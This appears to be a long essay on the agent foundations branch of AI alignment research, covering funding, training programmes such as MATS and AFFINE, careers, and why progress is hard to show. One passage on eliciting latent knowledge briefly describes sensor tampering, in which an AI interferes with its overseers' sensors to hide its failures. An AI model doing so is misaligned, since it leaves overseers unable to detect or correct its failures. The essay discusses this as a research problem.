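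The quick formation of Gillen's team suggests that, by 2026, some experienced people were willing to take agent foundations jobs once a well-funded employer offered them. Money may not have been the only attraction, since Gillen also mentions the chance to speed up research with AI and colleagues who share his love of theory. He had doubts about joining because Resolution's work on automation might help make AI more capable. He expects Resolution to avoid such research, but says that joining does not mean his team endorses everything else Resolution does.

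### Why this proposal succeeded

Resolution credits its success first to its founders. Irving had worked on language models and alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK institute. Daniel Murfet, who leads research at Timaeus, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. Their colleagues had already run a research fund and a research organisation. The former MIRI researchers had strong records in their own field, but in 2024 they had no agreed leader.

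Resolution could also spend a lot of money usefully, because it needs computing power for automated research and security good enough for AI companies to trust it with their most advanced models. A large organisation can spread these costs across many projects, and Resolution expected it to be easier to raise money for one large organisation than for several small ones. A few theorists who mostly need salaries cannot make the same case for $100 million, even if their ideas are very good.

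The portfolio also made it easier to include risky research. Irving said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a few people could be enough for one area and that success in a single area might justify the whole organisation. A funder would need much more confidence in agent foundations to fund it alone than to fund it as one of several bets.

Resolution was also lucky in its timing. Coefficient Giving was ready to make large grants quickly, and in 2026 it was looking for people to start new organisations. Its *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety projects, says there are critical problems "that no one owns". Resolution expects more money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. It says a shortage of experienced researchers who can help found organisations is one of the things holding up this spending, and it worries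 that its own hiring may make the shortage worse.

These are Resolution's views, and Coefficient Giving may have had other reasons, but they suggest that the money now comes with an expectation of fairly quick results. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hopes the right definitions are simple, so that good theorists with AI tools could make progress on some problems in six months or a year. If alignment needs decades of deep theory, he thinks the situation is "very rough". Gillen also doubts that his team's work will help much if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers efforts to delay it a higher priority.

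## Could a newcomer find a mentor, training and a job?

Resolution's agent foundations team planned to hire experienced researchers first, so its money did little for newcomers in 2026. A mathematics or physics graduate who accepted the call for more theory still had to learn the material, find a supervisor, pay the rent for a year or two, and eventually find a job.

### Learning the material

Someone who wants to do empirical alignment research can take an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, a training nonprofit, and then a machine-learning bootcamp. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* complained that BlueDot had dropped its agent foundations module. Three of the five items in BlueDot's short unit on why alignment is difficult were about training models on human or AI feedback. The commenter had put together an alternative course, but thought it would go much better if someone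 like Wentworth took it over.

A physics PhD student asked in the same discussion what to do next. The student was used to picking up unfamiliar mathematics, thought AI was going to kill everyone, and was happy to be "an underpaid gopher" for somebody with grand theoretical ambitions, but had no research ideas yet. The only lead was to apply to MATS, the mentoring programme, which might mean ending up working on easy problems. One reply recommended thinking about minds from scratch and looking at existing research only from a distance. Others thought MATS was a good place to learn what the options were. Benson-Tilsen objected that MATS would use up motivation the student could have put into real research, and would surround the student with people doing something else.

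AFFINE, the field network that had earlier sought grants for former MIRI researchers, tried to provide an alternative by running a seminar at Hostačov, near Prague, from 28 April to 28 May 2026. AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* offered 30 free places with food and lodging. It required no advanced mathematics and was aimed particularly at people who had not yet studied alignment in depth. Participants would spend the month learning existing ideas and explaining them to one another, without trying to produce original research.

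It is hard to tell how many people wanted this training. AFFINE extended its deadline by two weeks, and one rejected applicant concluded that too few good people had applied. But Bagiński and Roberts reported an "influx of applications" in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* and opened the seminar to remote participants.

The organisers relied on peer teaching because, AFFINE said afterwards, few truly good mentors are available. They had planned on two full-time mentors for the thirty participants, and later thanked 19 mentors, including Demski and Kosoy, though some were there only temporarily. Participants used an app to list topics they could explain, and others could book sessions with them. AFFINE also preferred peer teaching because it thought that following a single mentor discourages the independence future researchers will need.

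Peer teaching seems a sensible way to spread ideas that one participant already understands, but it is probably much worse at helping a beginner judge whether a new idea is good. AFFINE wants to give each participant a regular mentor next time, which suggests the first group had less guidance than it needed.

The organisers had more trouble with expectations. They told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted so that they could do that. It eventually helped to say outright that the aim was ambitious theory, with nothing empirical and nothing that anyone could make much headway on in a month. AFFINE thinks participants did relax, but admits that it can't measure this.

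The participants had some reason to suspect that they were being judged. AFFINE had advertised that, if it found the money, it would extend the seminar to a year-long fellowship for the ten or so "most promising" people. It planned to choose them partly by how well they helped others learn, and not by whether they produced papers.

A month after the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. They rated its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. On average they were still in touch with 7.3 people they had met there.

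These ratings show that people liked the seminar and made friends, which matters in a field where many work alone. They are very weak evidence about research careers. Someone can enjoy the seminar and then go back to a software job, and one month is too soon to judge a long-term effect. Some participants had never intended to become researchers, because they worked, or wanted to work, in governance or public communication. A better measure would be how many of the thirty are doing agent foundations research in two or three years, compared with similar applicants who did not get a place.

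AFFINE wrote that "the numbers don't matter". It has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027, but a longer fellowship was still only a plan after the first seminar. To prepare, its three core organisers asked for enough money to pay themselves minimum wage for two months.

### Who is able to do the work?

AFFINE told applicants that being a fast learner who cares about the truth was far more important than knowing any particular subject. Wentworth's standard, roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, is much more demanding. He didn't require the credential, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. In the comments on his essay, he explained that he mainly meant the wide range of applied mathematics that physicists know. People usually start making progress on a hard alignment problem by noticing that it resembles something they have seen elsewhere and using the tools that worked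 there.

One commenter doubted that technical skill was the main obstacle and thought the work depended more on temperament, especially a willingness to stay confused for years. Darwin and Einstein both went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another commenter found this view appealing but was sceptical, because they had seen no promising output from people who attempted such work without being visibly quite smart.

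Wentworth complained that the field recruits mainly through student clubs. A commenter with figures from MATS replied that only about 20% of the fellows in its last four or so programmes had been undergraduates. About half of those accepted were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with a doctorate rises from 20% to 28% over four successive cohorts.

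So Wentworth's description does not fit MATS fellows, although some of them may have first heard about AI safety in a student club years earlier. The figures are weaker evidence against his claim about skill. He said that doctorates in almost all other technical fields, including machine learning, don't give people the general technical ability of a physics PhD, and MATS's figures don't show how many of its fellows' doctorates were in physics.

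Another commenter asked whether anyone had checked if physics postdocs who take up the core problems make progress or just stay stuck for longer. Checking this would be a much better test than counting degrees, but it would take years, and research performance is hard to predict even in areas with quicker results. MATS (2026) found that application information explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted which applicants got in but not how well they did in the program.

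Demski wrote that he judges the fit of people he supervises as roughly their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill. Someone with great philosophical depth and almost no mathematics could be an acceptable fit but would struggle with proofs, while a pure mathematician might not see which theorems are worth proving. Applicants to another mathematical project at MATS need to be at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university. These standards are partly for different jobs. A newcomer with a supervisor can rely on the supervisor's judgement about which questions matter, whereas Wentworth was describing people who could enter the field without that guidance.

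### Finding a supervisor

MATS had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, according to its *Summer 2026*. It divides its research into tracks, and each track into "streams", groups of fellows under one or more mentors. Of the eight stream descriptions in the autumn 2026 theory track, only Demski's, on when people can justifiably trust an AI, was labelled agent foundations. The others covered subjects such as singular learning theory, AI welfare and ARC's work on neural networks.

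By default, Demski gives each fellow an hour a week, plus a two-hour group meeting. In an earlier cohort, the typical fellow shared a mentor with two others. If Demski takes three people at a time and runs a stream in all three of MATS's yearly cohorts, he could train nine newcomers a year, more than McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Each would get only 10 to 12 weeks unless MATS extended the fellowship. Dovetail's fellowship and PIBBSS, which brings people from other sciences into alignment, add some places.

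Plenty of people say they are interested in theory. The table below uses figures for summer 2026 from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. "Ranked" applicants were on at least one stream's list of people it would take, and got either an offer or a place on the waiting list.

| Track the applicant selected | Applied | Reached the final stage | Ranked | Offered a place | Waiting list |
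|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 39 |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 40 |
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 63 |

Applicants could select several tracks, so the rows overlap, and the 36 offers are not 36 places in theory. Still, about 33% of the theory applicants who reached the final stage were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 23% of the empirical applicants. Of those ranked, 48% of the theory applicants got an offer, compared with 73% of the empirical applicants. The simplest explanation is that mentors found more suitable people interested in theory than they had room for, but theory mentors may just have ranked more people per place. Either way, the figures do not suggest that MATS had trouble filling theory places, although they do not show how many of these applicants wanted agent foundations in particular.

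MATS as a whole has sometimes had more prospective mentors than it needed. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. Twelve advisers rated the mentors, and MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some with lower scores to keep the research diverse, which may have helped smaller subjects like agent foundations.

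Mentors also supervise fellows differently in empirical work. One mentor proposes concrete projects and tells fellows not to expect to work on their own ideas. In MATS's largest group of empirical streams, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects at the start, and fellows try some out for about a week before choosing. Demski's fellows have until about the second week to settle on a topic with him, and working out how to state the problem is part of the research. His approach probably teaches fellows more about choosing problems, but it leaves them less time to finish a project.

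A newcomer could also look for a university supervisor. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models, says safety is now a very popular topic. But most of the interest comes from computer scientists who work on existing models. At the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), one of seven internship mentors listed the foundations of intelligence and agency as his subject. His questions about how agents learn abstract models and what they should remember are close to agent foundations, but a student could also study them as fairly ordinary machine-learning research.

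### Paying for the first year

The few people who get into an agent foundations stream at MATS start with the same funding as other fellows. The stipend was $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 and will be $6,400 a month in the cohort that starts in January 2027, plus housing and meals. MATS also funds extensions of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for one.

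AFFINE could not match this. It covered food and lodging but was still looking for money for stipends when it advertised the seminar. On-site participants could not keep even a part-time job during the month, so those without savings might have been unable to pay their rent at home.

Without a programme, a newcomer needs a grant. Benson-Tilsen thought a person like the physics student could start serious work on $30,000 a year, less than half of what the MATS stipend would come to over a full year. Another commenter, who disagreed with him about MATS, also wanted some fellows to have one or two years of unconditional funding and was working on a way to provide it. Such grants would be cheap compared with salaries, but funders would have to choose people who had not yet produced much, and the usual short grants favour research with quick results. A commenter with a Cambridge PhD in string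 theory wrote, "Please feel free to offer to fund me". Another had tried several times to work on the hard problems, isolated and unfunded, and had burned out each time.

A PhD is probably the most secure way to pay for several years of study, if the student can find a supervisor who accepts the topic. It also requires a long commitment, which is a serious drawback for someone who expects superintelligence within five years.

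### Getting a post

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They complained most about a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise juniors. Organisations therefore tried to hire people who could already work with little help, and relied heavily on references from colleagues they trusted. Mentors are scarce across AI safety, and especially in agent foundations.

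Many people volunteer to mentor at MATS, but mentoring there is a smaller commitment than hiring someone. A mentor spends about an hour a week with each fellow for a few months, while MATS pays the fellow and provides a research manager. An employer has to pay and train a new hire for years, and deal with the consequences of a bad choice.

The two fields differ most in what a good reference can lead to. Fellows in MATS's large empirical group usually finish as first or joint first author of a paper, and often move on to Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI, where some of their mentors already work. An equally good reference from Demski would help with perhaps half a dozen employers, most of which have only a few staff. Resolution, a new team, made these options more attractive in 2026, but it can't hire many graduates.

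Most employers also want a different type of researcher. MATS distinguishes "Iterators", who quickly run experiments within an existing research programme, from "Connectors", who create new programmes. Agent foundations mostly needs Connectors. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, based on 31 interviews from 2024, ranks Iterators first for AI companies' safety teams and for small technical organisations. It lists Connectors only under independent research, where they come second. MATS later explained that most organisations start with one Connector who has a new idea, and everyone else they hire iterates on it. A newcomer with a talent for new ideas may therefore have to found an organisation to get the job they want.

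There are no good figures on careers in agent foundations. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but this covers every subject. When it followed up with a 2024 extension cohort that December, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job. Many people did not go straight into a salaried post, even from a well-connected programme.

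Those who do get a job can earn far more than a fellow. Resolution's lowest advertised salary, $236,000 a year, is about three times what the newer MATS stipend would come to over twelve months. AI companies also pay their researchers very well. But agent foundations jobs have not been secure, even at MIRI, with its large reserves. A theorist who loses a job usually has to look for a grant or change subject, whereas a machine-learning researcher can apply to many other employers.

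### Would the skills be useful elsewhere?

Hubinger and Barnett found work at Anthropic and in technical governance after doing theory, but both already had research experience, which newcomers lack. Some of the best evidence on newcomers comes from MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, which looks at the applicants that different empirical streams chose in summer 2026. Mathematics mattered most in interpretability. With other scores held equal, an applicant whose mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about three times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream. Mathematics made almost no difference for streams that test models for dangerous capabilities. The interpretability result rests on at most 41 successful applicants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

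But a mathematician has this advantage before doing any agent foundations. The field adds practice at finding the right concepts and noticing when a question is badly posed. Employers say they want something similar, which they call research taste, but it is hard to demonstrate without a paper or a reference. Someone who spends two years on definitions that do not work out may learn a lot but have little to put on a CV, whereas two years of experiments would at least produce code that an employer can read.

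This may change as AI takes over more routine research. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, and employers expected to need fewer juniors to carry out other people's plans. AFFINE also expects AI to become very good at well-specified problems, so that progress will depend on people who can find the right questions. Graduates who train for these jobs now are relying on employers' guesses, and MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well the 2024 interviews had predicted demand.

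The seminar also helped people who never planned to do theory. Participants who worked in governance or communication told AFFINE that it had helped them much more than the governance events they had attended. AFFINE had first thought it was a mistake to have them at a theory seminar, but now plans to invite more people like them.

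## Why is progress in this field so hard to show?

Researchers who live on grants or fellowships have to ask for more money every few months or years. Funders then look for legible progress, meaning progress an outsider can recognise and judge. Experimenters can usually show some, but theorists often can't.

### Alice and Bob

Wentworth thinks this difference is the main reason most alignment researchers end up on easier problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, with computer science degrees from middling universities. Each gets a short grant or a place on a programme like MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what an AI knows. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends his months on debate, gets some small but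 tangible results, and keeps working on it.

Alice might also keep trying until she burned out, or her funders might notice that she had produced nothing and stop paying her. Nobody has to be lazy or dishonest for this to happen. Funders can easily see that Bob has made progress, but they can hardly measure how much his work improves humanity's chances, so they reward the progress they can see. If this happens to enough people, most of the field ends up working on easier problems.

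Wentworth points out that researchers would end up on easier problems whether or not those were the right ones. His model therefore can't show that alignment research has gone wrong, but it does mean that the number of people working on a problem is poor evidence of how much it matters.

One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought the example was "massively overconfident" about both research topics. No theorem rules out either approach, and the commenter suspected that people often declare a problem hopeless after stopping "at the first apparent hurdle". If so, some researchers like Alice in the example leave too early.

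Neither Alice nor Bob works on agent foundations, but Alice's difficulty should be at least as common there. Altair had worked for more than three years without a theory ready to check, much longer than a typical grant lasts.

Wentworth also applies the model to AI companies. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's views can be stretched to permit racing, so the executive adopts those. The story is a caricature, and Wentworth offers no other evidence. But if he is right, it would help explain why companies that employ many alignment researchers have so few jobs in agent foundations, a field whose founders thought developers might not get a second attempt.

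### Three rounds of grants

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 newcomers enter alignment, with 30 choosing agent foundations and 70 empirical work. At the end of each grant, a foundations researcher has a 30% chance of renewal and an empirical researcher has an 80% chance. After three cycles, about 1 foundations researcher and 36 empirical researchers remain, so the foundations share falls from 30% to about 2%.

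The table shows what happens if a call for more theory doubles the number of people who choose agent foundations, or if funders double the renewal rate instead.

| Newcomers choosing foundations | Renewal rate for foundations | Foundations researchers after three cycles | Empirical researchers after three cycles | Foundations share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 0.8 | 35.8 | 2% |
| 60 | 30% | 1.6 | 20.5 | 7% |
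| 30 | 60% | 6.5 | 35.8 | 15% |
| 60 | 60% | 13.0 | 20.5 | 39% |

Let $f$ be the share of newcomers who choose foundations, $r$ and $s$ the renewal rates for foundations and empirical work, and $n$ the number of cycles. The ratio of foundations researchers to empirical researchers is then

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\times\left(\frac{r}{s}\right)^n$$

A call for more theory changes how many newcomers choose foundations, which counts once, while the gap in renewal rates compounds every cycle. At a 30% renewal rate, foundations would need 240 newcomers to have as many researchers left after three cycles as it would have from 30 newcomers at a 60% rate.

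The result looks less extreme if 100 new people arrive every cycle. The foundations group then settles at about 43 people and the empirical group at 350, which gives foundations about 11% of the total. But 30 of the 43 are on their first grant, and only about one has had three renewals, compared with about 179 in the empirical group. A field like this could have a fairly healthy headcount but almost nobody who could supervise the newcomers.

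Real renewal rates may be very different from these. MATS accepts most fellows who apply for an extension, though that is across all subjects. Some people who lose their funding find a new grant, as Demski did after he lost his job. A low renewal rate may also be justified if most of the projects are making no progress. The example leaves out the largest single loss of posts in agent foundations, which came from MIRI's decision to close its team.

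Most calls for more theory were aimed at newcomers choosing what to work on, and included nothing to support them in their second or third year. Soares's offer of MIRI funding in 2022 was an exception. Wentworth's proposal for a separate community might also help, but only if that community had funders or reviewers who could recognise progress on hard problems.

### Turning away before trying

Some newcomers may never get as far as Alice. In Wentworth's other explanation, a third researcher, Carol, begins to study eliciting latent knowledge and notices the problem of sensor tampering. An AI that interferes with the sensors people use to check on it can hide its failures completely. People then can't learn from those failures, confirm that a fix worked, or train the AI to do better. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors.

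Wentworth thinks that when a researcher first considers the core of the alignment problem, she sees no way to start, and within seconds she flinches and goes back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and say the problem is impossible without it. She may say that she is only aiming for marginal progress, or that her work will help with near-term AIs, which can then solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't ask how her work bears on superintelligence, because her friends treat it as useful.

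Better renewal rates would not help Carol, because she never applies for money to work on the hard problem. Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can see a way to start, such as physicists. He thinks this would deal with flinching and keep these people from being weeded out, since they would make progress. But a physicist may have a workable approach for years before a funder can see any result, and at renewal time would look much like Alice.

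The evidence for flinching is weaker than the evidence for selection. The theory is about what other people think within a few seconds, and Wentworth expects anyone who is argued out of one rationalisation to find another. A researcher who chose an easier problem for good reasons would therefore find it hard to prove him wrong. Wentworth mentions a workshop where participants tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. They apparently reproduced one of Carol's responses very reliably, adding an assumption and calling the level impossible without it. But how people approach a puzzle level is only weak evidence of how they choose a career.

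A reader of his essay doubted that people flinch like this, since the alignment community rewards anyone who points out an important new difficulty. Another reader replied that it certainly happens. He or she recalled researchers openly admitting five years earlier that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat and have friends, so they would look for funding for something vaguely related. This is evidence of a problem, but it fits the selection model better, because these researchers knew what they were giving up and did it for an income.

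### The comparison with string theory

Most sciences can show progress through experiments, but Altair does not think experiments would help him at this stage. Nate Showell, commenting on *Agent foundations*, compared the field to string theory, drawing on the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's criticism. String theorists study scales that no experiment can reach, and in Showell's view agent foundations researchers do much the same when they study idealised superintelligence. He thought they used humans and existing AI models mainly to fit their theories, and made no testable predictions about them.

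Altair answered that this was a misconception. He wants a general theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Showell asked to see such predictions, and said he doubted that the idealised models were relevant because the field had persistently failed to connect them with real systems.

Cole Wyeth gave the example of his prediction that language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at predicting data from Solomonoff's universal distribution, an idealised rule that favours sequences short programs can produce. An experiment apparently confirmed this. He also pointed to work by Peter Bloem, which he had not yet studied, in which a model trained first on similar data became better at predicting text.

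Wyeth called the connection "very loose" and said he was working on a better example. His prediction answers the criticism that the field's work doesn't apply to existing models. But it is about how models learn, and Wyeth suggested that "learning foundations" might be a better name for the intuition behind it. A prediction about goals, self-modification or trust would be much stronger evidence for the field's central ideas.

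An anonymous outsider argued for experiments at greater length, saying that for every mathematical model that describes the world well, vastly more look similar but fail. Researchers can only tell them apart by observation. They can't experiment on superintelligence, but they can study humans, and they can query existing AI models very cheaply. The critic asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency that applied to neither. Soares expects the first artificial minds to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal, so a theory that only fits tidy agents might not apply to them either.

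Supporters answer such objections by pointing to the theory of computation. As Altair notes in *Agent foundations*, people designed programming languages that could express any computation before they had machines to run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have developed a general theory of computation without knowing anything about transistors, if they had believed the world depended on it. He adds that nuclear physicists got reactions mostly right on the first try, though they had years of laboratory measurements to work from.

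Another commenter gave more examples of successful pure thought, including Einstein's thought experiments and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". This commenter argued that most experiments are forgotten too, and that the few great successes of pure thought account for a large share of scientific progress. The critic replied that these ideas survived only because scientists then tested them. Without checking it against the world, the critic said, nobody would know that the theory of computation was useful, or when it stopped being a good guide.

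Altair intends to apply his theory, so both sides agree that a theory must eventually be tested against evidence, but they disagree about how long that can wait. Even if Altair is right, the history of computing doesn't help a funder decide in year three whether a particular theorist is like Turing or like the many people whose mathematics nobody ever used.

Experienced researchers can change their minds without a decisive result. Richard Ngo once argued that simple equations suit planets, but that people who study happiness or start-ups do better with experiments. When a critic quoted this argument, Ngo replied that his position had changed "dramatically" and that researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

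### What would count as progress?

Theorems are the easiest kind of progress to check, but a correct theorem can miss the point, as Demski and his colleagues felt about one of their own tiling theorems. Theorems also come late in the research. Altair expects researchers to discard even more definitions and conjectures than theorems, and outsiders will see very little of that work.

MIRI preferred to measure progress by deconfusion. Nate Soares said the logical induction paper excited him because somebody could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, which nobody could do a few years earlier. No particular algorithm or theorem in the paper excited him, and he still thought the theory was only a partial answer.

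This kind of progress is hard to publish. Soares knew of no venue in AI for a paper reporting that researchers who "used to be confused about X" now understand it a little better. The new understanding usually sounds obvious once stated, so it doesn't look like much of a result. He apologised that his own academic papers explained poorly what he had been confused about. He also accepted that, for now, people would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

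His account does suggest a test. He thinks clearer concepts can be taught, so people who learn them should stop making certain mistakes. In 1998, he says, even serious thinkers about AI risk made confused remarks such as "we could just unplug it". Twenty years later, a fourteen-year-old could skip that stage by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Researchers could test newer ideas by giving students a set of alignment proposals and checking whether those who had studied embedded agency found more of the flaws. But Bostrom's book is mostly informal argument, so its success is weak evidence about whether the mathematics helps.

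Uptake by other researchers would be another sign of progress. Soares did not expect machine-learning researchers to use logical induction, and said they weren't supposed to. Uptake by other theorists is a fairer test at this stage, but citations among a dozen people do not prove much. A respected outsider's opinion can be more persuasive. Open Philanthropy made its larger grant to MIRI in 2017 mainly because one outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction.

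Researchers can also say in advance what would worry them, which gives outsiders something to check. Altair's anonymous critic recalled Wentworth once saying that if theory moved faster than expected while practice moved slower, the theory might be losing touch with reality. About two years later, according to the critic, Wentworth tried to build a product with practical uses and failed, but did not seem very worried. A product can fail for many reasons, so this is not strong evidence against his theory.

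### MIRI's decision to publish less

MIRI made its own progress even harder to see. In November 2018, Soares announced that the organisation would keep most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them.

One reason was that MIRI could not tell which results would help people build more capable AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single rounded number. This makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster, so a result like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory, however, was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI's work might resemble either, and it could take years to find out which.

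Soares also wanted researchers to think more freely. He said many at MIRI avoided having new ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether those ideas were dangerous. They reported that their discussions ranged further at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Writing for outsiders also took time, and he did not think many people would benefit from half-finished ideas.

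He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess recruits, get outside feedback and raise money. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment but expected MIRI to bear most of the other effects in full. MIRI could accept this partly because money had become less of a constraint. Researchers elsewhere with similar interests didn't necessarily have that advantage, and they lost a source of ideas and collaborators.

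MIRI continued to publish some agent foundations research under the policy, including *Embedded Agency* and *Cartesian frames*, and its engineering programme was more secretive. But Demski also had experience of highly secretive work at MIRI. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote that such work lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that his impression was that this slows it down significantly, though some at MIRI disagreed. He also found it hard to see how secret results would ever help. The idea was always that "something would happen" if MIRI found something good enough, but he did not know what. He still thinks that some work, roughly research into dangerous AI capabilities, should be secret, but for his own research he has experimented with video calls that anyone can join.

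Soares relied on reports from closed retreats and Demski on his own experience, so neither had a proper comparison. Soares also argued that solitary or isolated people often did early-stage science. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* pointed out that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, though the commenter did not know how many were technical.

In 2018 Soares wrote that none of the people involved in the engineering programme expected the research "to die soon". Two years later, he and Yudkowsky had lost most of their hope in it. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, but the researchers' sense of momentum had misled them about the programme's prospects, and outsiders had seen too little of the work to correct them.

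Outsiders who can't evaluate the research itself may judge it by the mood of the people who do it. One commenter, whom MIRI had supported in the past, wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. The commenter thinks the broad goals of agent foundations are still essential to any serious attempt at alignment.

### Legible problems and legible progress

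Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) applies the word "legible" to problems instead of results. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are then unlikely to release an AI until the problem is solved. Solving it removes a reason to wait, so the AI is released sooner and there is less time to work on problems the leaders don't understand.

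Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems may do harm, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He also thought that problems leaders can't see are likely to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and therefore neglected.

Clearer explanations of the problem might attract newcomers to agent foundations and even some first grants, but renewals would still depend on whether funders could judge the results. A chief executive can easily understand why people want an AI that lets them switch it off, but may have no idea whether a theorem about an agent's preferences brings them closer to one.

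Dai's argument also assumes that leaders would wait. One reader doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". The reader added that legible problems might be more important, in which case Dai's advice would draw scarce talent into "fruitless navel-gazing", and asked for examples.

Dai then published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. Many of the problems are philosophical. He thought some had become clearer to others over the years, perhaps partly through his efforts, but he felt some hopelessness about ever explaining all of them to the people who matter. One hope he had was that future AI advisers might understand them, if AI becomes good enough at philosophy.

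### In defence of tractable problems

Wentworth calls choosing problems because they are easy "streetlighting", after a joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. The drunk knows where he lost his keys, but alignment researchers don't know where the solution is, so it is more reasonable for them to start with easy problems. This supports the reviewer of Wentworth's essay who had defended such choices as sensible.

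Leo Gao defended this approach with an example from the history of AI. Many language researchers used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern matchers that made no progress towards real understanding. They were partly right about the networks' weaknesses, but making the networks bigger achieved far more than the approaches that aimed at intelligence directly. Gao agreed that most prosaic alignment work is basically streetlighting, which means choosing problems because they are easy to work on. But he thought a field could advance quickly even if most of its work was poor, and that progress on a hard problem often comes from work that doesn't seem to address it directly.

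Wentworth accepted some of this. He complained that the poor work in alignment also attracted the most followers. He proposed judging research by whether it would still be relevant after people had solved the rest of the problem and several other things had changed. This standard is sensible but hard to apply without some idea of what the solution will look like.

Gao replied that the most popular work on AI capabilities hadn't been what mattered either. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and almost nobody noticed the early paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size. So neglected work can turn out to be crucial, which is encouraging for theorists. But agent foundations researchers have no number that tracks their progress, as the people who scaled up language models did. Those people could watch a measured error fall as the models grew, so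 they didn't need other academics' approval to know they were getting somewhere.

Easier problems can also be steps towards harder ones. As Dai summarises Christiano's view, researchers may need to learn to align current models before they can align much more capable ones. One commenter on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* felt strongly that people should invest in early deconfusion work, but still thought it made sense for Kwa to choose more concrete problems if deconfusion didn't seem useful to him.

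Tractability is a good reason to choose a problem only if people can estimate it. If most researchers who try a hard problem leave after one grant, nobody finds out what they could have done in five years, and the problem may look less tractable than it is. One commenter on Wentworth's essay agreed that good early work can be illegible for years, but had no solution to the difficulty this creates in deciding whom to fund and persuading others to fund them.

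## Did newcomers have good reasons to decline?

Some people probably ignored the calls for more theory because they thought agent foundations was a bad use of their time. Since MIRI made its case in 2014, AI had advanced quickly without any theory of agency, and newcomers had many more kinds of alignment work to choose from.

### Too little time

The timelines argument has two premises, that agent foundations needs decades and that superintelligence is only years away. If both are true, a newcomer's work won't be finished in time. Soares's estimate that the research would need about a century supports the first premise, and Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance of a superintelligence within a year supports the second. A commenter on Wentworth's essay added that AI companies would still have to adopt a finished theory, and that mainstream AI "is not going to adopt a new paradigm overnight".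 The commenter thought that people who expect superintelligence within about five years should work within current methods.

The argument from short timelines was weaker when the calls began, since the median estimate among MIRI's researchers in late 2023 was still nine years to human-level AI. That year a supporter of agent foundations called Yudkowsky's view that time was too short "at best premature", arguing that nobody knows the timelines and that short ones make every approach less likely to succeed. Wentworth has made a similar point about interpretability. He thinks it is plausibly on track to handle the core problems of alignment if people have about ten times as much time as they seem to have.

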